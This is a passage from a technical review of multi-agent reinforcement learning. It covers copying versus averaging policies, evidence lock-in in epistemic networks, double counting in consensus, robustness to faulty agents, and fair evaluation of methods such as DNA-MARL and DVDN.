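Slower copying avoids the disaster but still doesn't help. Going spreads until 3/13 of the drivers go, as in the Nash equilibrium described earlier. Both policies then earn −0.77, slightly worse than the starting average of −0.73. The average would be highest, at −0.69, if 2/13 of the drivers went, but going still scores higher there, so it keeps spreading. Each agent's score is its own return, while the goal is to raise the population's average. Benjamin and Abate chose individual scores because the average return is the same for everyone and so can't be used to compare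 policies. In the traffic game, though, a policy can score well at other drivers' expense.

The rewards may explain why copying did so well in all four spreading tasks. In each task, only agents that stand still can earn more than the minimum reward. Every agent needs to learn to stand still in a good place, so it makes sense to copy that skill. A single policy can also send agents to different places, because its actions depend on where the agent is. If all agents copy "go to the nearest corner and stay there", they will still cover all four corners.

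These experiments support copying when agents need the same skills and their positions already keep them apart. They don't test the harder case, where agents in the same situation have to choose differently. Copying may still have reduced diversity, since smaller radii generally did better than larger ones in the spreading tasks, most clearly when agents had to cover the four corners. In that task, increasing the rounds from one to ten also slightly lowered returns at radii of 0.2 to 0.6.

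### Copying the majority or copying the best

The best network also depends on whom agents copy. In a simulation by Lazer and Friedman, groups of problem solvers did better in networks that spread information slowly, but in an experiment with people by Mason and Watts, groups did better in networks that spread it quickly. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that a difference in copying rules could account for both earlier results.

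They simulated 100 agents searching for a good solution among all 32,768 strings of 15 binary digits. In the simple version of the task, each digit adds to the payoff separately. In the complex version, a digit's contribution depends on other digits, so an agent that changes one digit at a time can get stuck on a solution that no single change improves, even though much better ones exist.

In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, each agent looks at three or nine randomly chosen contacts at every step. Under the "best member" rule it considers the solution with the highest payoff, and under "conformity" it considers the most common one. It switches only if that solution pays more than its own. Otherwise it tries changing one digit of its own solution and keeps the change if it helps. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, for 200 steps each time, and used ten networks. One network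 linked every agent to every other. In the other nine, each agent had 19 contacts, but the networks differed in how many links information had to cross between agents.

In the simple task, groups eventually found the best solution under every rule, and they found it fastest by copying the best member. In the complex task, copying the best member did best early on, but the whole group soon settled on the same mediocre solution. Conformity with three contacts gave the best final results. An agent's three contacts often all have different solutions, so there is no majority to copy and the agent keeps exploring. But once several agents have found a good solution, it spreads.

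The effect of the network reversed when the copying rule changed. When agents copied the best of three contacts, groups did better in networks where information had further to travel. The correlation between the network's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between agents) and the average payoff was 0.83. When agents followed the majority, it was −0.77. These figures come from only ten networks, some with the same diameter, so the change of sign is more informative than the exact values. Agents who copy the best contact need a slow network to give them time to explore before a good solution takes over. Conformity already leaves room for exploring, so groups that use it do better when the network spreads discoveries quickly.

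Benjamin and Abate's rule is a softened form of copying the best member. Small radii did better in their spreading tasks, as Barkoczi and Galesic's results would suggest, but larger radii did better in cluster and target agreement because those tasks reward meeting, which makes agreement most of the goal. In Barkoczi and Galesic's task, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what the others choose, so early agreement only cuts the search short.

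Following the majority also differs from averaging, because the majority's solution is one that some agent has tried, while the average of two good solutions may be a bad one. The simulations are therefore a better guide to choosing a network for copying solutions than for averaging them.

### When the score is too noisy

Barkoczi and Galesic's agents see every payoff exactly, but reinforcement learners have to estimate their scores, which can depend heavily on luck. Suppose a target pays 1 per step and all other cells pay 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the 20 scoring steps used in the 2024 and 2025 studies, an agent already on the target scores 8.8. An agent with the same policy that needs ten steps to get there scores 2.3. Extending the trial to 100 steps doesn't narrow the gap of 6.5, because both agents earn the same from the eleventh step on. Averaging several trials from different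 starting points would help.

Here is a case where averaging would also work. Two robots are each looking for the best speed, and a robot's loss is the square of its distance from that speed. One robot is off by 1 and the other by 3, and each is equally likely to be too fast or too slow. If they average their speeds, they end up off by 1 when their errors have opposite signs and by 2 when they have the same sign, so the expected loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. If both adopt the policy with the better score, the loss is 1 when the scores are in the right order and 9 when they are not. The true scores differ by 8, and each robot's score has independent noise:

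| Standard deviation of the noise in each score | Chance of picking the better policy | Expected loss from copying | Expected loss from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 71% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 61% | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Copying beats averaging only if the scores pick the better policy more than about 81 per cent of the time, which here means noise below about 6.4. With noise of 10, the robots could reach that accuracy by averaging the scores from three separate trials. Averaging their speeds needs no scores, but it works only because a speed between two reasonable speeds is also reasonable. For the two robots at the pillar, copying based on even a poor score would be better than averaging.

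More neighbours can make the problem worse, because the top score is then more likely to be due to luck. Suppose one policy is truly better than all the others by twice the standard deviation of the noise, and the others are equally good. It gets the top score 92 per cent of the time against one other policy, 67 per cent against nine and 32 per cent against 99. If every agent in a group of 100 always adopts the policy with the top score, the best policy will usually disappear, because even the agent that found it will switch to another.

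A higher temperature protects against this by keeping several policies in use. When Benjamin and Abate made agents almost always copy the top-scoring policy, returns were generally lower and more variable than when the temperature rose from 0.001 to 1 during training. They attributed this to noisy scores and to the loss of diversity in the spreading tasks.

An agent can also test a neighbour's policy before adopting it. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents switch only if the new solution beats their own, and a learner could similarly rerun both policies from comparable starting points. The second trial takes extra time, but its noise is independent of any luck that made the neighbour's policy look better in the first.

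## How wrong estimates spread through a network

A run of unlucky rewards or a lucky score can mislead a group of learners. When agents average their estimates, independent errors tend to cancel, but each error also spreads to agents that didn't make it.

### Giving up on the better action

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four hypothetical medical researchers who know an old treatment well and wonder whether a new one is better. Each researcher's belief is the probability they assign to the new treatment being better, and each uses the treatment that seems better. Only two of them, C and D, start with a belief above one half, so only they try the new treatment. The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials go badly. A result that bad has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

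| Researcher | Belief at the start | Belief after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four now prefer the old treatment. Using it reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Both trials go this badly 16 per cent of the time. If D had not heard C's result, D's belief would have fallen only to 0.56, and D would have tried the new treatment again.

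Zollman's simulations use a larger version of this problem, a two-armed bandit (named after slot machines). Action A pays 1 with probability 0.5, as every agent knows. Action B pays 1 with probability 0.5 + ε, but the agents think that 0.5 − ε is also possible. In each round, an agent takes the action it favours n times, sees its own and its neighbours' results, and updates its belief c that B is better. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, give the formula for this update. In terms of odds, it is

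c/(1 − c) ← c/(1 − c) × [(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)]^(successes − failures)

where only trials of B count. Zollman set ε to 0.001 and n to 1,000. At those settings, about 46 per cent of batches contain more failures than successes, so misleading evidence is almost as common as sound evidence. One batch typically shifts the odds by about 13 per cent. In a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, all the agents receive the same batches and their beliefs move together.

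Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each group size on three networks: a ring, a wheel (a ring with one agent linked to all the others) and a complete network. The ring found the better action, B, most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six agents. For six agents, success rates ranged between 80 and 90 per cent, and the share of possible links that a network contained predicted success better than any other common measure. Removing any link would have split four of the five most reliable networks in two. When only one agent was still trying B, the chance that nobody would try it in the next round was almost three times as high in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

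When agents underestimate an action, the error persists because they stop choosing the action and get no new results to correct their estimate. Overestimates are corrected because agents keep choosing the action and see its results. Zollman's groups always settled on the familiar action when it was the better one.

### How hard the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each, and compared the ring with the complete network. With ten agents and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B paid off with probability 0.51, and it disappeared from 0.525 upwards. This happens because misleading batches become rare, dropping from about 25 per cent of batches at 0.51 to 5 per cent at 0.525.

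Wrong estimates are also less of a risk in larger groups. With 100 agents and Zollman's original ε, the ring succeeded in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, and the complete network 20. Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage, because short runs of results are misleading more often. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting of this model in which the complete network was more reliable, but in most settings it was equally reliable and faster.

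With Zollman's settings, a group that settles on the wrong action loses 0.001 per trial, or 0.2 per cent of its reward. Lock-in is a serious risk only if the actions differ by a meaningful amount and the agents still can't tell which is better because the rewards are too noisy or the data too limited.

### Forced exploration

Agents in this model always take the action they think best, but reinforcement learners usually don't, and this changes the advice. In a 2016 study, Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated agents that usually took the action with the higher average payoff so far but took the other at a fixed rate. The worse action always had a payoff of 0, while the better one had a mean payoff of 1 with a standard deviation of 9. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the test with eight agents. When the agents explored 5 per cent of the time, those in a ring earned more than those in a complete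 network, but at 35 per cent those in the complete network earned more. Both differences shrank when the better action had a higher mean payoff or its payoffs were less noisy.

Extra links help agents correct a wrong estimate if they never abandon an action completely. By a rough calculation, telling a success rate of 0.51 from one of 0.5 takes about 10,000 trials, enough to make the gap twice the standard error. Suppose ten agents all wrongly judge B the worse action but still try it in 5 per cent of their steps. In a complete network, where every agent sees all the results, they collect 10,000 trials in 20,000 steps. On a ring, where each agent sees only its own and two neighbours' results, an agent needs about 67,000 steps. An agent alone would need 200,000.

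Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, calls exploration a public good, because the agent that tries a doubtful action bears any loss while the whole group benefits from the evidence. Agents that each set their exploration rate for their own benefit may therefore explore too little. A designer can avoid this by setting one rate for the whole group and not letting it fall to zero early.

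Removing links between agents, or giving them initial beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change, can also keep a group's behaviour varied. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that such measures can also do harm, because the group may not agree quickly on a good option. If learners can explore safely, it makes more sense to keep the links and explore. A sparser network is worth considering when trying a doubtful action is dangerous or expensive.

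Exploration is not enough if agents gain by matching one another. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, add a bonus k to an action's expected payoff for every neighbour that took it in the last round and subtract k for every neighbour that took the other action. Suppose an agent correctly expects a payoff of 0.6 from B and 0.5 from A, but all nine of its neighbours chose A. Together, the bonuses and penalties favour A by 18k, so the agent chooses A whenever k is above about 0.006, even though it knows B is better. Weatherall and O'Connor found that this pressure to conform generally made groups less accurate and could leave them permanently divided. In a task that rewards meeting at one place, as some of Benjamin and Abate's do, the designer may have to move several agents at once.

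### Hearing the same evidence twice

Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a diner who posts a bad review of a restaurant. A second person reads it, goes to the restaurant with low expectations and posts another bad review. The first diner sees the second review, takes it as confirmation and posts again. The researchers use the term "data incest" for cases like this, where an agent gets its own information back and mistakes it for independent evidence.

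Agents A, B and C each observe the same value once, with a noise variance of 1. They observe 8, 4 and 3, so the best estimate is the average, 5.

1. A sends its 8 to B and C.
2. B averages it with its own observation and gets 6. C gets 5.5.
3. B and C send these estimates back to A, each labelled as resting on two observations.
4. A treats the reports as independent of its own observation. It gives its 8 a weight of one and each report a weight of two, and gets (8 + 12 + 11)/5 = 6.2.

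A's own observation now makes up three fifths of the estimate. A also counts five observations when only three exist, so it calculates a variance of 0.2. The true variance is 0.44, compared with 0.33 for a plain average of the three. Double counting therefore pulls the estimate towards whatever evidence circulated first and always makes the agent too confident.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose subtracting the repeats. Their rule uses the record of who heard from whom to count how often each piece of evidence appears in the incoming messages, then chooses weights so that each piece counts once. Here, it adds B's and C's reports and subtracts A's original message: (12 + 11 − 8)/(2 + 2 − 1) = 5. In their version, a central administrator keeps the record and uses the same idea to combine the logarithms of probabilities.

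### When the source is out of sight

An agent can subtract a message only if it has received it. Suppose a fourth agent hears from B and C but not from A. It knows that both reports contain A's observation, but it doesn't know what A observed. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, call this "information confounding" and show how much information even perfectly rational agents lose because of it.

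Let n neighbours each average one private observation with the same observation from A. A's noise makes up half the error in every report, so averaging the reports can't reduce it. The variance of the average is (1 + 1/n)/4. This is equivalent to 4n/(n + 1) independent observations, a figure that never reaches four:

| Neighbours | Observations behind their reports | Independent observations the reports are worth |
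|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 101 | 3.96 |

Dasaratha and He also studied agents that arrive in generations, where everyone sees the previous generation's estimates. In symmetric networks, each new generation eventually adds the equivalent of at most two observations, however many members it has. If agents see all members of several past generations, the limit is four. In simulations on Facebook friendship networks from various universities, agents lost between 25 and 74 per cent of the available observations. These agents know the entire network and discount correlated reports optimally, so learners that use fixed weights would do no better.

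The loss shrinks if agents share new evidence as well as their estimates. Dasaratha and He found that a mentorship scheme, in which senior members tell newcomers their private observations, could correct almost all of a large loss. Reinforcement learners can do this by sending new rewards or corrections, labelled with the agent and time they came from, so that receivers can discard repeats. The labels take extra bandwidth, but no agent needs to know the whole network.

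Repeated averaging also counts the same opinions many times, as Zollman notes. A doubly stochastic weight matrix keeps the agents' influence equal but doesn't correct any count of evidence they keep. Suppose two agents have each visited a state ten times and, at every exchange, add the other's visit count to their own. Each count doubles at every exchange and reaches 320 after five, although there were only 20 visits in total. If the step size is 1 divided by the number of visits including the latest, the next observation moves the estimate 1/321 of the way to the observed value instead of 1/21, and learning almost stops. The experience weights of Woo and colleagues avoid this because they count only an agent's own visits since the last exchange.

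### Agreement without accuracy

Before agents exchange anything, it is reasonable to judge the group by how closely its members agree. If ten agents each make one observation with a standard deviation of 1, the spread of their estimates shows how noisy the observations are, and the average will typically be off by 0.32.

Averaging with a doubly stochastic matrix shrinks the spread of the agents' estimates but doesn't change their average. After enough rounds the spread may be 0.01, while the average is still typically off by 0.32. Treating the ten final estimates as independent would give a standard error of about 0.003, which is a hundred times too small. The spread at that point reflects how long the agents have been averaging rather than how accurate they are, so they can agree closely even when they have locked in to the worse action.

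Estimates that agents have not fused with their neighbours' are more informative about uncertainty than fused ones. If the agents share a task and each keeps a second estimate based only on its own rewards, the spread of these private estimates still shows how uncertain the group is. In a team with private rewards, the spread also reflects differences between the rewards, so each agent would have to track the noise in its own estimate instead.

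### An agent that never averages

The proofs for team learning assume that every agent applies the averaging rule. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied what happens when one agent breaks this rule by ignoring everything it receives, while still sending its own estimates to its neighbours. They used discounted rewards and the version of Zhang and colleagues' networked actor-critic in which agents learn state values and a formula for the team's reward.

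With three agents, the weights might be:

| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to one, so the matrix looks valid, but its left eigenvector is (0, 0, 1), which gives C all the long-run influence. Suppose an action is worth 4 to A, 4 to B and −2 to C. The team average is 2, so the team should prefer the action to doing nothing. If C's estimate stays at −2 and A and B only average, their estimates fall from 4 to 2, then 0.67, then −0.22. Their gap to C shrinks by a third each round, so both approach −2.

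A and B also keep learning from their own rewards, which pull their estimates back towards 4. If they learn first and then average, their estimates settle at −1 with a step size of 0.1, at −1.88 with a step size of 0.01, and at −2 with step sizes that shrink to zero. Small steps normally make estimates more accurate, but here they give C more influence, because A and B add less of their own evidence between rounds of averaging.

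Figura and colleagues studied what happens when one agent does not average its estimates with its neighbours' and all agents use linear formulas for their estimates. They proved that, while policies are fixed, every agent's value function and estimate of the team reward converge with probability 1 to the ones that fit the non-averaging agent's rewards alone. The policies then converge to a point that serves that agent's objective, within the limits of what the formulas can represent and what small policy changes can improve. The agent can also invent its rewards, and the others then work towards a goal that no agent's real rewards reflect.

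In one simulation, five agents moved on a six-by-six grid. Each lost reward for every collision and for every cell between it and its target. When all five averaged their value estimates with their neighbours', they learned near-optimal policies and reached their targets. When one stopped averaging, it still learned a near-optimal policy, but the other four performed poorly, and only that agent had reached its target in the final positions shown. Its rewards didn't depend on whether the others reached their targets, so value estimates based on those rewards didn't guide the others toward them.

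An agent can cause this problem without being malicious. An agent with a broken receiver has the same row in the matrix, and so does the leader in the older skill-weighted method. An agent that has crashed but keeps sending its last table will draw the other agents towards that table. Private rewards make the problem hard to notice, because the team's values are expected to differ from A's and B's own.

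Sending rewards instead of estimates would limit the damage. If every reward must be between −10 and 10, one agent out of 20 that sends false values can shift the average reward by at most 1, provided that the other agents relay messages unchanged. When the agents send estimates, the same agent can eventually replace the average.

### Discarding extreme values

The usual defence is trimming, in which each agent sorts the numbers it receives, discards the H largest and H smallest, and averages the rest, where H is the most agents that may be faulty. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can fail when agents trim each parameter of a formula separately.

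In one example, three honest agents and one faulty agent are all linked to one another. There are two states, and honest agent i receives a reward of i in the first and i − 4 in the second. The honest agents' average reward is therefore 2 in the first state and −2 in the second. The agents fit a formula with two parameters, the reward in the first state and the change in reward from the first state to the second. The faulty agent always sends 5 for the first-state reward and −10 for the change.

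Trimming removes the 5 and the lowest honest level, so the agents learn the level from agents 2 and 3. It also removes the −10 and the highest honest change, so they learn the change from agents 1 and 2. The two biases reinforce each other. With small steps and equally common states, the estimates settle at 3.5 for the first state and −2.5 for the second. The 3.5 is higher than any honest agent's reward, even though the agents discarded every number the faulty agent sent.

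Figura and colleagues' remedy is to trim a single number per update. When all agents use the same features, an honest agent's latest correction changes its parameters in only one direction, which the current state determines. A receiver can therefore work out roughly how large its neighbour's correction was:

1. It subtracts its own old parameters from the neighbour's message.
2. It keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the direction of the current features, and divides by the step size and the squared length of the feature list. The result is an estimate of the neighbour's temporal-difference error.
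3. It discards up to H of the largest errors that exceed its own and up to H of the smallest that fall below its own.
4. It averages the remaining errors and applies the result to its own parameters.

The estimate in the second step is exact once the agents' parameters agree. However many parameters a faulty agent sends, the receiver uses only one number from them and discards that number if it is extreme. In the example, this prevented the overestimate. The neural network version protects less, because it uses the new method only for the last layer and trims the hidden layers parameter by parameter.

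### How many faulty agents a network can tolerate

The guarantee covers "Byzantine" agents, which may follow any policy and send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. Under its assumptions, the honest agents' estimates converge to a common, bounded value. If the faulty agents' policies eventually converge, the honest agents end up with policies near a local optimum for their own average reward. Trimming protects only against false messages, so faulty agents can still do harm through their actions in the environment.

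The network must be (2H + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains a member with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Even a fully connected network needs at least 4H + 1 agents to meet this condition, so it takes five agents to tolerate one faulty agent and nine to tolerate two. The four-agent example above is too small. Rings and square grids can't tolerate even one faulty agent, because every agent would need at least three neighbours, and agents in a ring or at the corners of a grid have only two. The paper's abstract allows H faulty agents in each honest agent's neighbourhood, but its formal assumptions allow only H in the whole network, so the stricter limit is the safer one for designers to use.

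These requirements conflict with the case for sparse networks. A ring may prevent early lock-in on a hard problem, but a single faulty agent can take it over. A well-connected network whose agents keep exploring addresses both risks. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a related result by Holman and Bruner, who added biased agents to the bandit model and found that better-connected networks did better.

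### When the outlier is honest

A trimming rule can't distinguish a dishonest agent from an honest one in an unusual position. It can therefore remove the most important message, such as the report from the only sensor near a fire. Suppose five honest agents, all linked to one another, use a rule that allows for one faulty member. An action gives four of them a reward of 1 and the fifth a reward of −9. The average is −1, so the team should avoid the action. But each of the four discards the fifth agent's number and settles on 1. The fifth keeps averaging with them and, if the steps are small, also ends up close to 1. The team then takes the action and receives a total reward of −5 each time.

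Trimming, like weighting neighbours by similarity, can discard the only informed estimate of a state that the other agents have never visited. Weighting estimates by visit counts would normally prevent this, but a faulty agent can report false counts.

A related rule can permanently split a group whose members share genuine results. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) used the bandit model with agents that treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone with very different beliefs. Such groups can divide into camps with stable, opposing beliefs, which typically makes them less accurate. The paper compares this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two groups of doctors see much of the same evidence but distrust evidence from the other group. An agent that distrusts estimates far from its own learns less from the neighbours most likely to correct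 it.

H should reflect a realistic number of faults, because raising it discards more honest evidence. When agents' rewards differ widely, an authenticated record of rewards, with a limit on the size of each, is safer than trimming if privacy and bandwidth allow it. If they don't, the agents can log which neighbours' values they discard and in which states. A neighbour whose values they discard in only a few states may have information the others lack, and someone can check its sensors before cutting it off.

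## Testing shared learning against independent learners

Designers can rarely tell from theory whether sharing will do more good than harm in a particular task, so they need to test a group that shares against an otherwise identical group that doesn't.

### What a fair test needs

The cleanest way to remove fusion is to run the same program with the identity matrix as its weight matrix. Agents then ignore their neighbours, while the networks, step sizes and exploration stay the same. Many published trials instead compare a new method with a standard independent learner that also differs in several other ways.

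For a team with private rewards, cutting the links also changes what each agent is trying to achieve. A full trial therefore needs four groups, all with the same number of agents and the same number of steps per agent:

- agents that share;
- the same agents with the identity matrix, each learning from its own reward;
- the same unlinked agents, each learning from the team's average reward;
- a central learner that trains on everybody's data.

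If unlinked agents with the team reward do as well as the sharing agents, the benefit came from changing the objective, and it might be enough for agents to send each other their rewards. The central learner's performance shows roughly how much sharing could help. A single independent agent is a poor baseline for a group of ten, because the group has ten times the data.

Each method also needs the same tuning effort. In the earlier example of a drifting value, four sharing agents had about half the error of a lone agent when each method used its best step size. At a step size of 0.5, which suits neither method, they had about a quarter of the lone agent's error, so a badly tuned trial would have doubled the apparent benefit of sharing.

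Trials need several runs, each with a different seed (the starting point for its random numbers). Agents that share become alike, so ten agents in one run don't provide ten independent results. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as informative as that of 1.2 independent agents. The sample size is therefore the number of runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, ten runs per method give the difference between two averages a standard error of 0.022, so a gain of 0.04 is barely detectable. With three runs per method, the gain would have to be about 0.08 to be detectable.

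Testers should score the agents' behaviour with learning switched off, not their fused tables. The regret simulation described earlier mistakenly scored the tables. Testers should also report the whole learning curve, since sharing can help early and hurt later, and how many numbers each agent sends per step. If messages take time or energy, independent agents could use that time or energy to collect more experience.

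### Hunters that share tables, episodes or sight

When writing *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (1993), Tan knew of no earlier study that compared cooperating learners with an equal number of independent ones. The agents were hunters that used Q-learning to chase randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter saw only the nearest prey within a square around itself.

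In the main test of sharing what agents have learned, two hunters chased one prey and either could catch it alone. Some pairs shared a single Q-table. Others kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third arrangement, each hunter sent its partner the full episode of sensations, actions and rewards that led to a catch, and the partner replayed it as if it were its own.

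All these pairs learned faster than independent hunters and ended at the same level, as one would expect when agents learn the same task. Tan found no conclusive difference between the ways of sharing. The best interval for averaging tables depended on how far the hunters could see. Novices learned fastest when they received episodes from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey.

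The methods require different amounts of communication. A hunter that sees four cells in every direction has 81 possible positions for the prey, one state for seeing nothing, and four actions, so its table holds 328 values. Sending the table every 10 steps takes about 33 numbers per step, and sending it every 200 steps takes fewer than two. Sending episodes takes about four numbers per step, for the prey's two coordinates, the action and the reward. Hunters with different fields of view can also share episodes if the receiver can interpret them, whereas averaging requires tables with the same entries.

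Sharing sight gave less consistent results. Each hunter that saw no prey used its partner's report instead, adjusted for the distance between them. Compared with independent hunters, these pairs performed as follows:

| Field of view | During training | In the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Worse | Same |
| Middle | Same | Better |
| Longest | Better | Better |

A short-sighted partner's reports were accurate but didn't last long enough to be useful, because the partner often lost the prey before the other hunter could learn to follow them.

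Tan also tried a task in which two hunters had to close in on the same prey together. When there were two prey, independent hunters often chased different ones. Hunters that could see each other learned more slowly at first, because they had many more states to learn about, but soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared sightings of prey learned even more slowly at first but performed best in the end. These gains came from better observations, so they are not evidence for fusing values. A test of fusion has to give the same observations to the agents that fuse values and to the independent learners.

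### DNA-MARL: averaging the targets

Zhang and colleagues' networked agents average their critics' weights, which works when every agent sees the full state. If agents see only their surroundings, two identical critics can give different values at the same moment because they receive different observations. Averaging the weights then doesn't produce the team's value.

*Networked Agents in the Dark* presents DNA-MARL, short for double networked averaging, which also averages the numbers that the critics learn to predict. In its actor-critic version, the agents do the following after an episode:

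1. For every time step, each agent computes a target y = r + γV(o′) from its own reward r and its own next observation o′.
2. The agents average their targets with their neighbours' over K rounds, matching them by time step.
3. Each agent trains its critic to predict the averaged target from its own observation. It makes an action more likely if the averaged target exceeded the critic's prediction, and less likely if it fell short.
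4. At regular intervals, the agents also average the weights of their critics and policies.

Suppose γ is 0.9. One agent receives a reward of 0 and values its next observation at 4, so its target is 3.6. Its teammate receives a reward of 10 and values its next observation at 2, so its target is 11.8. After full averaging, both use 7.7. The first agent can therefore learn to repeat an action that brought it no reward but helped its teammate. The agents never send their observations or actions, and they don't communicate after training.

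In the settings the researchers selected for these trials, the network was very sparse, with only one randomly chosen pair of agents able to communicate in each round. The actor-critic version used five rounds, which with three agents leaves on average about 3 per cent of the squared disagreement between their targets. The Q-learning version used one round, which leaves on average half of the disagreement, and one agent receives no information from the others.

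The researchers tested six tasks. In level-based foraging, three or four agents collect fruit on a grid, can see two cells in each direction, and may have to combine their strength to lift a fruit. The other tasks come from a standard set in which agents move around a plane: guarding a landmark from an adversary, spreading out over landmarks, and a game of tag in which three slow predators chase faster prey. Each method had ten seeds. The researchers tested it 41 times during training, with 100 episodes per seed each time, and reported the highest average return:

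| Task | Independent | Critics averaged | DNA-MARL | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Adversary | 16.30 | 16.46 | 17.68 | 17.39 |
| Spread | −94.39 | −93.49 | −91.96 | −92.19 |
| Tag | 19.10 | 19.63 | 26.09 | 26.63 |

DNA-MARL had a higher average than the independent learners in every task. In foraging, it closed 57 to 88 per cent of the gap between them and the central method. Averaging only the critics did worse than sharing nothing in all three foraging tasks, so having a network did not help by itself.

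The foraging results are the most reliable because DNA-MARL and the independent learners used the same network size, step size and type of memory. In the other three tasks, DNA-MARL's networks had memory and the independent learners' did not. Remembering where its prey was a moment ago helps a predator even without sharing, so part of the seven-point gain in tag may come from memory rather than fusion.

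The independent learners also pursued their own rewards. In tag, only the predator that catches the prey earns the ten points, so an independent predator earns nothing for driving the prey towards a teammate. The trial had no group of unlinked agents trained on the team's reward, so it can't separate the effect of better learning from that of a better objective.

Reporting the highest of 41 averages makes every method look a little better than it is. If a method had stopped improving and its averages had independent errors, the highest would be about 2.2 standard errors above its true level. For the foraging scores, that could be 0.02 or 0.03, which is not negligible next to gains of 0.04 to 0.07. Reporting the highest average also favours methods whose performance fluctuates. One remedy is to pick the best point in training using one set of episodes, then score the policies from that point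 again on new episodes.

### What the ablations removed

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed. For the actor-critic version, the researchers started with agents that averaged only critic weights, then had them also average targets, and finally policy weights. Averaging targets improved returns in four of the six tasks: easy and hard foraging, spread and tag. This supports their explanation that agents with different views need to share targets too.

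The experiments didn't include agents that averaged both sets of weights but not the targets, so it is unclear how much averaging the targets would add once agents already share their policies.

The Q-learning version, which has no separate policy network, did include such a test. Averaging the weights accounted for the improvement, and averaging the targets lowered returns in foraging. The researchers suggest that the best available policy may be to walk to the nearest fruit and try to lift it, regardless of what the other agents do. The single round of communication could also have lowered returns, since it leaves the agents with inconsistent targets.

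Each ablation used only five seeds. To get more data, the researchers included the two tests before and the two tests after the best one, then calculated confidence intervals from the resulting 25 scores per method. Neighbouring scores from one run resemble each other, so these intervals are too narrow. If all five scores from each run were identical, the true interval would be more than twice as wide as the printed one.

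The comparison between the Q-learning version of DNA-MARL and independent Q-learners is less convincing than the actor-critic one. DNA-MARL scored 0.88, 0.75 and 0.51 in foraging, while the independent learners scored 0.86, 0.70 and 0.42. But in the listed settings, DNA-MARL has a network twice as wide, a learning rate ten times as high, and five-step targets instead of one-step targets. The independent learners also took a random action in 5 per cent of steps during the tests, while DNA-MARL took none. Any of these differences could produce a gap of a few hundredths.

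### DVDN: averaging the errors

In *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents*, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) gave every agent, including the independent learners, the team's reward. This removes the change of objective that complicates the DNA-MARL results. The networked agents share only information about how far their combined prediction was off.

The method, DVDN, imitates a centralized method called value decomposition, which assumes that the team's Q-value is the sum of the agents' own Q-values. Training corrects only errors in the sum, so if one agent's prediction is 2 too high and another's is 2 too low, the sum is right and neither agent changes. Independent learners would each correct their own error.

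In DVDN, each agent computes its own temporal-difference error, averages it once with its neighbours' errors, and multiplies the result by the number of agents to estimate the sum. This estimate can be far off after one round. For example, suppose three agents on the line A–B–C use the Metropolis weights from earlier and have errors of 3, 0 and −1. The true sum is 2, but A computes 3 × (2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0) = 6, B gets 2, and C gets −2, so C moves its value estimate in the wrong direction. More rounds would help but would require more messages.

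A second version, for agents with the same kinds of observations and actions, adds gradient tracking. An agent's gradient g_i is the direction in which its own data would change the network's weights. Each agent also keeps z_i, an estimate of the group's average gradient, and updates it by

z_i ← Σ W(i, j) z_j + g_i(new) − g_i(old)

The agent then averages its network weights with its neighbours' and takes a step based on z_i. Suppose two agents have gradients of 4 and −2 and start with z equal to those gradients. Averaging gives each a z of 1. If their next gradients are 3 and −1, the changes of −1 and +1 turn the estimates into 0 and 2. These average 1, as do the new gradients. The agents' estimates can differ, but their average keeps matching the average gradient.

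Varela and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks with ten seeds and five million steps per run. Four of the tasks simulate teams of robots. The scores are again the highest of 41 averages:

| Task | Independent | DVDN | DVDN with gradient tracking | Central value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
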